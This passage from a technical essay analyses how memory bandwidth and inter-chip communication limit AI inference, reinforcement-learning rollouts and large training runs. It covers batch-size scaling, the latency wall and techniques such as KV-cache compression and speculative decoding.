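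*History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-weight model on mathematics problems at ByteDance. The average answer grew from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 in 320 training steps. By the table above, that tenfold increase in length would mean a thirteenfold increase in time on the same chips.

Spending has also grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The investment research firm Sacra puts the spending at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about 4.3 times as much as in the same period of 2025. Sacra notes that this figure covers more than serving customers, so it can't be treated as spending on inference.

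### Why part of training is now decode

In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, the text already exists. In reinforcement learning the model has to write its own training text. Each step has four parts:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem in a batch.
2. A program scores the answers, for example by checking a number or running tests on code.
3. The training software adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely.
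4. It copies the new weights to the chips that generate answers, and the next step begins.

Writing the answers is ordinary decode, and researchers call it rollout. DeepSeek's method, known as GRPO, compares each answer with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

He and colleagues usually generate 16 answers per problem in production. If all 16 get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, even though generating them took as much chip time as any others. The model also changes with each update, so developers can't generate one set of answers at the start and reuse it throughout training.

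Updating the weights takes much less time per token than generating the answers, because the answers are already complete and the chips can process their tokens in parallel. The share of each training step spent on generating answers therefore depends heavily on their length.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes training the same two models with shorter and then longer answers. In the early stage, generation took 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger one. In the later stage, where the reasoning grew longer, it took 81% and 87%, respectively.

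If memory bandwidth alone limits generation and arithmetic limits the weight updates, the more valuable hardware specification changed from FLOP/s to bandwidth during the larger model's training. Weight updates took 41% of the time in the early stage, so doubling the FLOP/s would have shortened an early step by about 20%, compared with about 12% for doubling the bandwidth. In the later stage, doubling the bandwidth would have saved 43% and doubling the FLOP/s at most 7%.

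Other measurements fit this pattern. With a 16,000-token limit on answers, He and colleagues found that generation took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model. With limits of 32,000 or higher, it took more than 95%. *SortedRL* (2026) found that generation used 70% of the computing resources with a 16,000-token limit, and names HBM bandwidth as the main constraint on generation speed. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% with answers of the length users typically get, and 58% with longer reasoning. On a model with only 1.5 billion weights, *SRT* (2026) found an average of 65% over four training algorithms, and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found at least 50%.

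Most of these papers introduce a method for speeding up generation, so the researchers had a reason to choose settings in which generation is slow. The two high figures from *CantoneseLLM v2* are stronger evidence because they were reported incidentally, in a project to build a language model.

### Idle chips during generation

In the simplest systems, generation time depends on the longest answers as well as on memory bandwidth, because the weights can't change until the model has finished every answer in the batch. A few answers are far longer than the rest. The larger *CantoneseLLM v2* model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but some ran to the limit of 16,384, and these took up most of the time.

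Chips that finish early have to wait. He et al. found that the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase, and that leading systems left more than 46% of their GPU resources unused overall. Faster memory or arithmetic does not help a GPU while it is idle.

The GPUs still working at the end of generation may each be producing only a few answers, so they read all the weights for very few tokens, which is the most memory-limited form of decode. Faster memory would let them finish sooner and shorten the wait for the others, so bandwidth affects how long a step takes even when most of the chips are idle.

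Developers can reduce the idle time by starting on the next batch before updating the weights, but some of the answers then come from a slightly outdated model. He et al. say that a one-step lag does not reduce accuracy, but that longer lags can.

### Work that uses the arithmetic units better

Several kinds of inference depend less on memory than a single long answer does. One is to make many short attempts at a problem. By the formula above, ten separate attempts of 10,000 tokens read 82 TB of cache, a tenth as much as one attempt of 100,000 tokens. The chips can also generate all ten at once, so each reading of the weights serves all of them. But no attempt can build on what another found, so this works better for problems that a model can solve in 10,000 tokens with some luck than for those that need a long argument.

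Nobody is waiting for an answer during reinforcement learning, or when a model writes synthetic text to train other models, so operators can use very large batches. For the 70-billion-weight model, such batches can bring an H100 to its arithmetic limit when answers are around 1,000 tokens long, but at 10,000 tokens reading the caches still limits speed.

Long prompts also shift work towards arithmetic, because the model reads them in parallel. In its analysis of a possible compute crunch, Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs serving Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion weights. Each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. While some users' replies are in decode, the chips can use their idle arithmetic units to read other users' prompts. The time for a whole batch of B users is then whichever of these is longer:

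- arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds
- memory: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

Above about 870 users, arithmetic is the limit. Epoch AI found that with 25,000 tokens of input, arithmetic becomes the limit at only 130 users, because attention arithmetic grows so fast with prompt length.

This is the strongest argument against treating inference as mainly a memory problem, but it assumes that the chips process every prompt from the beginning. An agent's prompt is mostly its earlier conversation, and the operator can keep that part of the KV cache from the previous turn. Quilici and colleagues report that more than 95% of the input in their coding-agent benchmark was already in the cache.

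About two thirds of the arithmetic in Epoch AI's example is for reading prompts. If 95% of each prompt were already stored, a batch of 870 users would need about 0.5 seconds of arithmetic and 1.3 seconds of memory reading, and memory would be the limit again. Agents usually have much longer contexts than 8,000 tokens, so the exact times would differ. Still, the example suggests that whether arithmetic or memory limits long-context work depends largely on how much of the context is new. Epoch AI describes software engineering requests as "more deeply memory-bound" than others.

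### How developers divide their computation

The share of computation limited by memory depends on what developers use their chips for. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computation about evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024 more went to R&D. Press reports used by Epoch AI imply that Anthropic's computation in 2025 came to about $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for serving, or 60% and 40%.

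The final training of released models accounts for only a small part of a company's R&D spending on computation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. They calculated 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their costs when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax's figure includes a video model whose training cost is very uncertain, and without its video models the share could be as low as 12%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

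It is unclear how much of this R&D is reinforcement learning. According to an Epoch AI analysis reported by The Decoder in 2025, the reasoning stage typically took between 10^23 and 10^24 operations, while the largest training runs took more than 10^26. But the reasoning stage was growing about tenfold every three to five months, fast enough to catch up in 2026. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, reinforcement learning took 1,697 GPU-hours and all the other training took 327. That project started from a model someone else had pretrained, however, so its ratio is weak evidence about frontier developers.

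Counting operations also makes reinforcement learning look smaller than it is. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% utilization for pretraining but only 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, and they use a lower range of 1 to 10% in their appendix. Suppose a run does 80% of its operations in pretraining, at 25% utilization, and 20% in reinforcement learning, at 10%. Reinforcement learning then takes 38% of the chips' time. Developers pay for chip time, so an estimate in FLOP can miss nearly half the cost of reinforcement learning.

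With some guesswork, we can use these figures to estimate a rough range for the whole company. We assume that serving and R&D each use half of the computation, as they did at OpenAI in 2025.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of serving that memory limits | 40% | 90% |
| Share of R&D that memory limits | 15% | 60% |
| Share of all computation | 28% | 75% |

In the low case, most users send long new prompts, operators serve them in large batches, and most experiments resemble pretraining. The high case for serving follows DeepSeek, which used ten machines for decode for every one for prefill. The high case for R&D assumes that reinforcement learning and synthetic data have become the main uses of research chips. An older projection, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, had a leading company in 2027 using 20% of its computation for synthetic data and another 5 to 10% for AI systems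 that do research.

About half is a reasonable guess for a frontier developer in 2026, but public information doesn't rule out either end of the range. The figure for bandwidth alone is probably a little lower, because some of the time counted here goes to waiting for slow answers or for messages between chips. The R&D figures are the weakest part of the estimate, because companies sometimes disclose what they spend on research computing but rarely how many tokens their models generate in that research.

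## How communication between chips limits the largest training runs

Pretraining uses a chip's arithmetic units better than reinforcement learning does, but the links between chips limit how large a pretraining run can get. Developers rarely let a run last more than six months, because better chips and methods would overtake it. To fit a larger run into the same time, they mostly add chips. The original Transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models, took 12 hours on 8 GPUs, while Llama 3.1 405B took about two months on around 16,000, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

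The more chips work on one model, the more data they have to exchange per second. In 2024 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a training run could get before this exchange slowed it down. That size depends on how developers split the work among the chips.

### Four ways to split a training run

In data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. It uses that share to calculate a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction to adjust each weight. The groups then combine their gradients so that every copy gets the same update.

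Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within each layer across GPUs, as in the roofline example where two chips shared one multiplication. The GPUs have to add up their partial sums after every one or two multiplications.

In pipeline parallelism, each GPU computes a block of consecutive layers, then sends the activations to the GPU that holds the next block.

Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models. It puts the experts on different GPUs, so a token's activations may have to move to another GPU at every layer.

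Developers combine these methods. Falcon-180B, an open model from 2023, was trained on 4,096 GPUs. They held 64 copies of the model, each split into 8 pipeline stages, with 8 GPUs sharing the matrices in each stage.

The table applies this split to a simplified dense model on H100s. The model has 100 layers, each with two matrices of 12,288 by 49,152 weights, for a total of about 121 billion weights. The batch is 4.2 million tokens, and each number takes two bytes. The traffic figures come from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas.

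| Method | What the GPUs exchange | How often | Received per GPU, per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients | Once per update | 7.4 GB |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial sums | Every one or two multiplications | 70 GB |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations | Between blocks of layers | 0.35 GB |

At the H100's 16-bit peak, the arithmetic for one update takes 0.75 seconds. The tensor-parallel traffic takes about 0.16 seconds over NVLink, so it can overlap with the arithmetic. It would take 1.4 seconds over the ordinary network between servers, nearly twice as long as the arithmetic, so developers usually keep tensor parallelism within a group of GPUs connected by NVLink. Sending the gradients takes only 0.15 seconds even on the slower network.

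Pipeline parallelism sends very little data but can leave GPUs idle. If the whole batch went through eight stages in one piece, only one stage would be working at a time. Developers therefore cut the batch into smaller pieces, called microbatches, and send them through one after another. With p stages and m microbatches, the idle share in a simple schedule is

(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m)

With eight pipeline stages and 32 microbatches, each GPU is idle 18% of the time. A newer schedule can eliminate this idle time if there are at least 2p − 1 microbatches, where p is the number of stages, but it needs about twice as much memory. Splitting a batch into more, smaller microbatches also reduces idle time, but each GPU then rereads its weights from HBM more often, which uses more memory bandwidth.

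### Why adding chips makes the links matter more

Suppose the developer in this example uses eight times as many GPUs to finish sooner, with 512 copies of the model instead of 64. Each GPU now processes an eighth as many tokens, so its arithmetic takes 0.09 seconds. But it holds as many weights as before, so it still has to exchange 7.4 GB of gradients. That exchange takes 0.15 seconds, so the network now limits the speed of training.

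Splitting the work in several ways at once slows the growth in traffic, because each method's traffic grows with the number of pieces it creates, and the number of GPUs is the product of those numbers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that with the best mix of methods for a dense model, total traffic grows only with the fourth root of the number of GPUs. Total arithmetic stays the same, so the traffic per operation still doubles when the number of GPUs rises sixteenfold.

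A larger model gives GPUs more arithmetic to do in each update, but they must also finish each update sooner if training is to take no longer. By the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding about how to get the best model from a given amount of computation, developers should train on about 20 tokens per weight. A model with ten times as many weights therefore needs ten times as many tokens and a hundred times as much arithmetic. If the batch size stays the same, each update involves only ten times as much arithmetic, so the run needs ten times as many updates. To finish in the same time as the smaller run, it must complete each update in a tenth of the time.

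### Critical batch size

A larger batch would reduce the number of updates and give data and pipeline parallelism more tokens to divide. But beyond some size, extra tokens in a batch do little good.

The gradient from a batch is an estimate based on a sample of text. With a small batch the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch lets the model learn almost twice as much per update. Once the estimate is accurate, more tokens barely change it. A 2018 study by Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this formula for the progress from one update:

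progress = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

Doubling the batch raises progress per update by 83% at a tenth of the critical batch size, by 33% at the critical size, and by only 5% at ten times the critical size. By the same formula, a run at the critical size needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of tokens.

Updates have to run in sequence because each gradient depends on the weights from the previous update. The layers also have to run in sequence because each takes the output of the one before. A pipeline can keep all the GPUs busy with different microbatches, but it doesn't move any single microbatch through the layers faster.

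The critical batch size rises as the model improves. A good model's remaining mistakes are subtle, so it takes more text to tell which changes would reduce them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used this argument and the Chinchilla results to estimate that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of the computation used in training. A run with a million times more computation could then use a batch only ten times larger.

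### The latency wall

These two sequences set a minimum time for a training run, however many chips it uses. The derivation needs the following symbols:

- T is the total arithmetic in the run, in FLOP.
- N is the number of weights.
- E is the number of experts per layer, of which each token uses one. A dense model has E = 1.
- b is the batch size in tokens.
- L is the number of layers, with two multiplications each.
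- t is the time allowed for the run.
- t_L is the shortest possible time for one multiplication, including the exchange of results with other chips.

With 20 tokens per weight, the run needs 20N/b updates. Each update goes forward through the layers to make predictions and back through them to calculate the gradient, which takes at least 4L multiplications in sequence. The run therefore takes at least 80 × N × L × t_L ÷ b. Setting this equal to t gives the largest possible model:

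N = b × t ÷ (80 × L × t_L)

Training takes about 6 FLOP per token for each weight in use, so T = 120 × N² ÷ E. Substituting the largest N gives

T = (3/160) × (1/E) × (b × t ÷ (L × t_L))²

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a batch of 4 million tokens, a model with 100 layers and a training run of three months. They measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a multiplication on an A100 and doubled it to allow for the network, so t_L is 9 microseconds. Under these assumptions, the largest dense model that could be trained would have about 440 trillion weights, and training it would take about 2×10^31 FLOP. The run would make 2.2 billion updates at 3.6 milliseconds each. Adding chips would not shorten the run, because the chips would already spend all their time waiting for one another.

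Current training runs are far below this limit. In training Falcon-180B, one matrix multiplication took about a millisecond, so a few microseconds of delay hardly mattered. But the limit is very sensitive to the formula's inputs. For example, doubling t_L would cut it to a quarter.

The assumed delay may be too short for ordinary networks. In a 2024 study of how far training could grow by 2030, Epoch AI calculated that an exchange among 16 servers takes about 50 microseconds with Nvidia's standard communication software. With 50 microseconds instead of 9, the formula puts the wall at only about 7×10^29. Epoch's own estimate was 3×10^30 to 10^32 because it also assumed larger batches and a longer run, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it appears.

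### Where runs become inefficient

Long before a run hits the latency wall, the GPUs start to waste much of their time moving data. At any moment, each GPU multiplies a block of weights by a small group of tokens. Halving both sides of the block cuts the arithmetic to a quarter but only halves the traffic over the links, so the blocks have a minimum size. The group of tokens also has a minimum size, because the GPU has to read and write its accumulated gradients in HBM for each group.

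Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a server with eight H100s needs a block of at least about 26,400 weights on a side and about 590 tokens to work efficiently. The size of the model and the batch then determine how many servers can work efficiently. At the limit, the model has about 13 trillion weights and the cluster has about 2.5 million H100s, which could do 2×10^28 FLOP in three months at their 16-bit peak. A larger cluster would still be faster, but each GPU would do less computation per second.

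They then tested this estimate with a simulation that models the memory inside each GPU and the different speeds of the links within and between servers. For each cluster, it tries every way of splitting the work and picks the fastest. They counted a run as inefficient when its utilization fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

For dense models, the simulation gave a limit of 3×10^27 FLOP on V100s, 3×10^28 on A100s and 2×10^28 on H100s. The H100 has a lower limit than the older A100 because Nvidia roughly tripled the chip's arithmetic speed but only about doubled its memory and network bandwidth. The H100 is clearly better by peak FLOP/s and trains models faster, but its efficiency starts to fall at a smaller training run size.

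The simulation leaves out broken GPUs, which are common in large clusters, so the real limits are probably somewhat lower.

### Better hardware or larger batches

The next table shows the simulated limit for dense models on H100s with various hardware improvements. In every case, the batch size grows with the sixth root of computation.

| Hardware | Efficient limit |
|---|---|
| H100s with 2024 networks | 2×10^28 FLOP |
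| All delays ten times shorter | 1×10^29 FLOP |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4×10^29 FLOP |
| Both | 5×10^31 FLOP |
| Shorter delays and unlimited network bandwidth | 9×10^31 FLOP |

Shorter delays alone raise the limit by a factor of 5 and faster links alone by a factor of 20, but the two together raise it by a factor of 2,500. This is because when only one improves, the other soon limits the run. Unlimited bandwidth raises the limit by less than a further factor of two.

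Achieving both improvements may not be realistic. A tenfold cut in latency would bring communication between GPUs to within a few times the latency of an ordinary memory read. Epoch AI notes that latency has improved more slowly than any other important hardware specification since the V100 came out in 2017.

Changing the assumption about batch size has an even larger effect, with no change to the chips:

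| Growth of the batch with total computation T | Batch for a million times more computation | Efficient limit |
|---|---|---|
| T^0.17 (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimate) | 10 times larger | 2×10^28 FLOP |
| T^0.235 (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) | 26 times larger | 3×10^30 FLOP |
| T^0.33 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 90 times larger | 3×10^33 FLOP |

The effect is so strong because a larger batch allows a larger run, which can in turn use a larger batch. The latency wall depends on the ratio of batch size to number of layers. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimate, both grow at about the same rate, so the ratio stays constant. If batch size grows faster than the number of layers, the ratio rises as runs get larger.

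DeepSeek's rule may not carry over to the largest runs. Many of the models it is based on were trained on more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider 3×10^33 "rather optimistic". Their closed formula also gives a gain of about a thousandfold, which is smaller than the simulation's. Still, even in the middle row the limit rises 150 times, more than with either hardware improvement alone.

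The number of layers matters as much as the batch size, but researchers know less about it. The rate at which layers are assumed to increase with model size comes from the Chinchilla models, whose designers did not test whether their shapes were best. According to Epoch AI, other experiments removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss of performance. If developers could train models with half the layers from the start, the latency wall would be four times further out.

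At the upper end of these ranges, developers would run out of money first. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that 10^30 FLOP on rented H100s would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 prices. At the same prices, a run at the 2×10^28 FLOP limit would have cost over $20 billion, but Anthropic alone now spends nearly half that on computing in a quarter.

### Newer evidence on batch size

Most work since 2024 supports faster growth than the sixth root. Zhang and colleagues found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the number of training tokens, D, and hardly on model size. *Power Lines* (2025) gives their result as 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens. (Epoch AI's version has 17.75 instead of 22.91, which makes little difference here.) *Power Lines* also reports a power law in D from its own experiments, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites further work in which the growth comes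 mostly from more training tokens.

Training a dense model with 2×10^28 FLOP would use about 260 trillion tokens. For that many tokens, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical batch size of about 136 million tokens, compared with 27 million in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation.

The training algorithm may allow still larger batches. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a model on 10.4 billion tokens with a newer optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical batch of about 1.2 million tokens for such a run. But the final loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by at most 0.001 for batches between 256,000 and 1 million tokens, and by at most 0.004 at 2 million. The researchers concluded that all these batches were below the critical size. The comparison is loose because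 studies differ in how much harm to training they use to define that size.

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured how the critical batch size changes as the open OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights are trained. It was near zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off. The researchers therefore trained the 1-billion-weight model on small batches at first and enlarged them later. The model ended up slightly better than the original after 43% fewer updates. If the same saving were possible in the largest runs, it would raise the latency wall about threefold.

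The levelling-off is harder to reconcile with a batch size that keeps growing with the number of tokens. Longer runs may level off later or at a higher value, but measurements on two small models aren't enough to settle this.

All these experiments are much smaller than the runs in question. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used Zhang and colleagues' rule to choose batch sizes for runs of up to 152 billion tokens, and kept them at least 20% below the value it gave to be safe. A run of 2×10^28 FLOP would use about 1,700 times as many tokens. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) says that the cost of experiments has severely limited research on the best batch size for large models. Frontier developers probably know more about this than they have published.

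With that caveat, the 2×10^28 limit now looks too low, even for H100s. Something closer to Epoch AI's 3×10^30 fits the newer measurements better.

### Larger groups of GPUs

Hardware has also changed since 2024. The simulation assumed NVLink groups of eight GPUs. Today's racks connect 72, so more of the tensor-parallel traffic can stay on NVLink.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's closed formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of replacing an eight-GPU server with a whole Rubin rack. With the revised Rubin specifications and the same 4-million-token batch, the bandwidth limit rises to nearly 10^32 FLOP, but latency would make a run inefficient at about 3×10^30. The true figure is probably below 3×10^30, because the simulation gave only 4×10^29 for H100s with NVLink speed everywhere. Still, the estimate suggests that 72-GPU racks have removed much of the bandwidth problem that set the 2024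 limit, and that latency is now the more serious limit.

An increase in peak FLOP/s alone would instead have made the minimum blocks larger and lowered the efficient limit, as it did between the A100 and the H100.

### Training across several data centres

The largest runs may need more electricity than one site can supply, so they may have to span several. Data parallelism suits such runs because the sites exchange gradients only once per update. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centres.

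Distance between data centres is not much of a constraint on the size of a training run. Epoch AI's study of growth to 2030 considered American data centres on a fibre loop 11,000 kilometres long. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and combining the gradients takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds. This allows about 240 million updates in 300 days. With batches of 60 million tokens, which GPT-4 is rumoured to have reached, a run could use about 6×10^31 FLOP.

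Bandwidth between sites matters more. Sending the gradients of a model with 16 trillion weights through a single 51.2-terabit switch would take about five seconds per update and cap the run at 3×10^28 FLOP. But companies can install many switches and fibres side by side. Epoch AI expected links of 4,000 to 20,000 terabits per second to be possible by 2030, enough for 3×10^29 to 2×10^31 FLOP, and judged that power and chip supply would limit training first.

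### How far away the limits are today

Recent runs are smaller than many outsiders had assumed. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that some took much less, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

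Anthropic expected to have passed this point by now. In a March 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger.

A run of 10^26 FLOP is 200 times below the 2024 limit for efficient training and 200,000 times below the latency wall. That figure covers only "most" runs, so some may be larger. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the size of AI training runs, guesses in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's next big pretraining run, due to start in January 2027, will take about 1.5×10^27 FLOP. That would be 13 times below the 2024 limit. McCandlish also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the rivals' runs may be larger.

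In 2024 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph noted that training runs were growing by a factor of 4.2 a year and would reach 2×10^28 FLOP in about three years. At that rate, Anthropic would now need almost four years to reach that size starting from 10^26 FLOP, or a little under two starting from Nesov's figure. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which make a model more capable without a larger run. Communication between chips is therefore unlikely to stop pretraining from growing in the next year or two, though it already affects how developers build their clusters.

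Current practice brings the latency wall somewhat closer. Developers often train on more than 20 tokens per weight, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run. This means more updates for a given amount of computation, and the wall falls in proportion to the increase in tokens per weight. At 60 tokens per weight, Nesov's guess for one group of Claude models, the wall would be a third as high as at 20, unless the batch grew too.

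Reinforcement learning limits the number of sequential updates much more tightly. If the model has to finish its answers before each update, the time to write the longest answer replaces the few milliseconds in the pretraining formula. In the earlier example with eight H100s, an answer of 10,000 tokens took 36 seconds, so three months would allow about 220,000 updates. Answers of 100,000 tokens, which took 21 minutes, would allow only about 6,000. Adding chips lets the model write more answers at once, but beyond a certain point it doesn't speed up each answer.

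## Ways around the memory and communication limits

Developers can also speed up an answer by giving the chips less to read. If arithmetic is not the limit, one decode step takes about

time per step = (weight bytes + users × cache bytes per user) ÷ bandwidth + exchanges × delay

and gives each user one token. Software can shrink the weights or the cache, or get more than one token out of each step. New hardware can raise the bandwidth or shorten the delay.

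### Smaller weights

Llama 3 70B takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, 70 GB at 8 and 35 GB at 4. At an H100's bandwidth, reading the weights alone limits one user to 24, 48 and 96 tokens per second.

Storing weights in fewer bits introduces rounding error. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that stores the weights of most of its experts at 4 bits each. DeepSeek applied the rounding during the last stage of training so that the model could adapt to it. On current chips, the 4-bit format helps only with memory, because multiplying 4-bit weights by 8-bit activations is no faster than multiplying two 8-bit numbers.

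### Smaller caches

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists three ways to shrink the KV cache: storing less per entry, storing fewer entries, and sharing entries between layers. Their savings multiply when combined.

Grouped-query attention, used in Llama 3 70B, makes each cache entry smaller by having query heads share key-value heads. Multi-query attention would use one key-value head for all 64 of that model's query heads, but *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) notes that sharing heads makes models worse because it removes weights. Multi-head latent attention instead stores one compressed list of numbers per token, from which the model can rebuild separate keys and values for every head. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports quality comparable to ordinary attention. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) puts DeepSeek-V3's cache at 70 KB per token, compared with 327 KB for Qwen-2.5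 72B and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B, which both use grouped-query attention.

DeepSeek-V4 reduces the number of entries by merging those of neighbouring tokens. In some layers it also uses sparse attention, in which the model reads only the entries that a small scoring program rates most relevant. With a million tokens of context, the cache is about 2% of the size needed for ordinary grouped-query attention at 16 bits. V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, adds sharing between layers and stores most of the cache at 4 bits.

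| DeepSeek model | Cache per token | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (2023) | 389 KB | |
| V3 (2024) | 70 KB | 5.6× |
| V4-Flash (2026) | 3.6 KB | 20× |
| V4.1-Flash (2026) | 0.89 KB | 4× |

*The V1 and V4-Flash figures follow from the ratios that DeepSeek gives.*

These figures are for storage, which can differ from the amount a chip has to read. When layers share a cache, each layer still has to read it, so sharing saves more capacity than bandwidth. Sparse attention saves more bandwidth than capacity, because every entry stays in memory but each layer of V4.1-Flash reads only 512 selected entries, plus the most recent tokens. Some layers still have to scan a compact index of the whole context to select those entries.

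The savings make long contexts much cheaper. In Erdil's example, reading a 36 GB cache at 100,000 tokens cost about $6 per million output tokens. V4.1-Flash's cache for the same context is 89 MB, so reading all of it would cost about 1.5 cents per million.

The effect of this compression on quality is harder to determine. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash performs better than V4-Flash, but V4.1-Flash also has almost twice as many weights and better training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression. When DeepSeek tested the changes separately, it found marginal or negligible losses in quality.

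### Fused kernels

A kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU. If every operation has its own kernel, each kernel writes its result to HBM and the next reads it back. A fused kernel does several operations while the data are still on the chip.

The best-known example is FlashAttention, from 2022, which computes attention in tiles. Without it, a chip would write a table to memory with a score for every pair of tokens. For a 10,000-token prompt, the table has 100 million entries per head. At 16 bits per entry, the tables for all of Llama 3 70B's heads and layers total about 1 TB. Writing and rereading them would take an H100 about 0.6 seconds, nearly as long as the 0.77 seconds of arithmetic for the prompt. The gain in decode is much smaller, because a new token adds only one row to each table.

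Fusion reduces memory traffic without changing the result, but it takes a lot of engineering and can only reduce traffic so far. For one operation in V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek halved the memory traffic with a fused kernel that reads each number once and writes it once. A kernel for that operation could reduce traffic further only if the data never left the chip.

### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The chip reads the large model's weights once for the whole group, as it does when processing a prompt.

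Yildirim, Huang and Chen (2026) explain in *A3C3* that rejection sampling leaves the large model's output probabilities unchanged. Suppose the large model would write "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40%, while the draft model writes "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20%. The program accepts every "dog" but only three quarters of the "cats", and replaces the rejected ones with "dog". The output is then "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40%, as it would be without the draft model.

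If each guess has a probability a of passing, independently of the others, a draft of k tokens gives on average

tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

This includes one token that the large model generates itself, which replaces the first wrong guess or, if every guess is correct, follows the last one. With four guesses, each with an 80% chance of being correct, the average is 3.36 tokens.

On an H100, a pass of the 8-bit 70-billion-weight model takes 20.9 milliseconds, and four guesses from a draft model with a billion weights add 1.2 milliseconds. One user then gets about 152 tokens per second instead of 48, and the bytes read per token fall from 70 GB to 22 GB. Longer drafts help less and less, since the average number of tokens per pass can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − a), where a is the chance that the large model accepts a guess. That limit is five here.

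Speculation wastes arithmetic because the large model processes five tokens to produce 3.36. This doesn't slow output when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. But with short contexts and 300 users, an H100 is already at its arithmetic limit, and speculation would cut total output by about a third. For this reason, *Give the Drafter a Second Chance to Guess* (2026) calls large batches the hardest case to justify.

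With long contexts, speculation has an advantage that larger batches lack, because all five tokens in a check share one reading of the user's cache. In the earlier example of eight H100s serving 347 users with 10,000 tokens each, the chips used only 15% of their peak arithmetic. Checking five tokens per user would raise this to about 74%, so speculation could still help on a full server if the software came close to peak speed.

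Published gains for large models are somewhat lower than those in the worked example. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a speed-up of 1.9 to 3.0 times for a large mixture-of-experts model. The draft model uses only the last 4,096 tokens, so drafting doesn't slow down as the context grows. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the number of guesses to the load. The drafter estimates how likely each guess is to pass, and the server checks fewer guesses when it is busy. DeepSeek uses this method in V4.1-Flash for serving users and generating answers in reinforcement learning.

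### Why experts save arithmetic but not memory

V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights in its main network but uses only 16 billion of them to generate each token. This reduces the arithmetic on weights by a factor of about 35 compared with a dense model of the same size, but the chips still have to store all the weights.

Serving a single user also takes less memory bandwidth, because the chips read only the experts that the token needs. With many users, different tokens use different experts, so the chips read nearly all of them. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts, as in DeepSeek-V3, an H100 needs a batch of about 9,600 tokens to reach its arithmetic limit, 32 times as many as for a dense model.

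Speculative decoding works less well on these models when there are few users. If experts were assigned at random, five tokens would use about 38 different ones per layer, compared with 8 for a single token. With 3.36 tokens accepted, the chip would read more expert data per accepted token than without speculation. Beam still gains from speculation, partly because neighbouring tokens often use the same experts and the chip reads the model's other weights less often per token. *HybridSpec* (2026) counts the extra experts before choosing the draft length. *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) predicts the best length to within one token in nearly all its tests on Nvidia GPUs.

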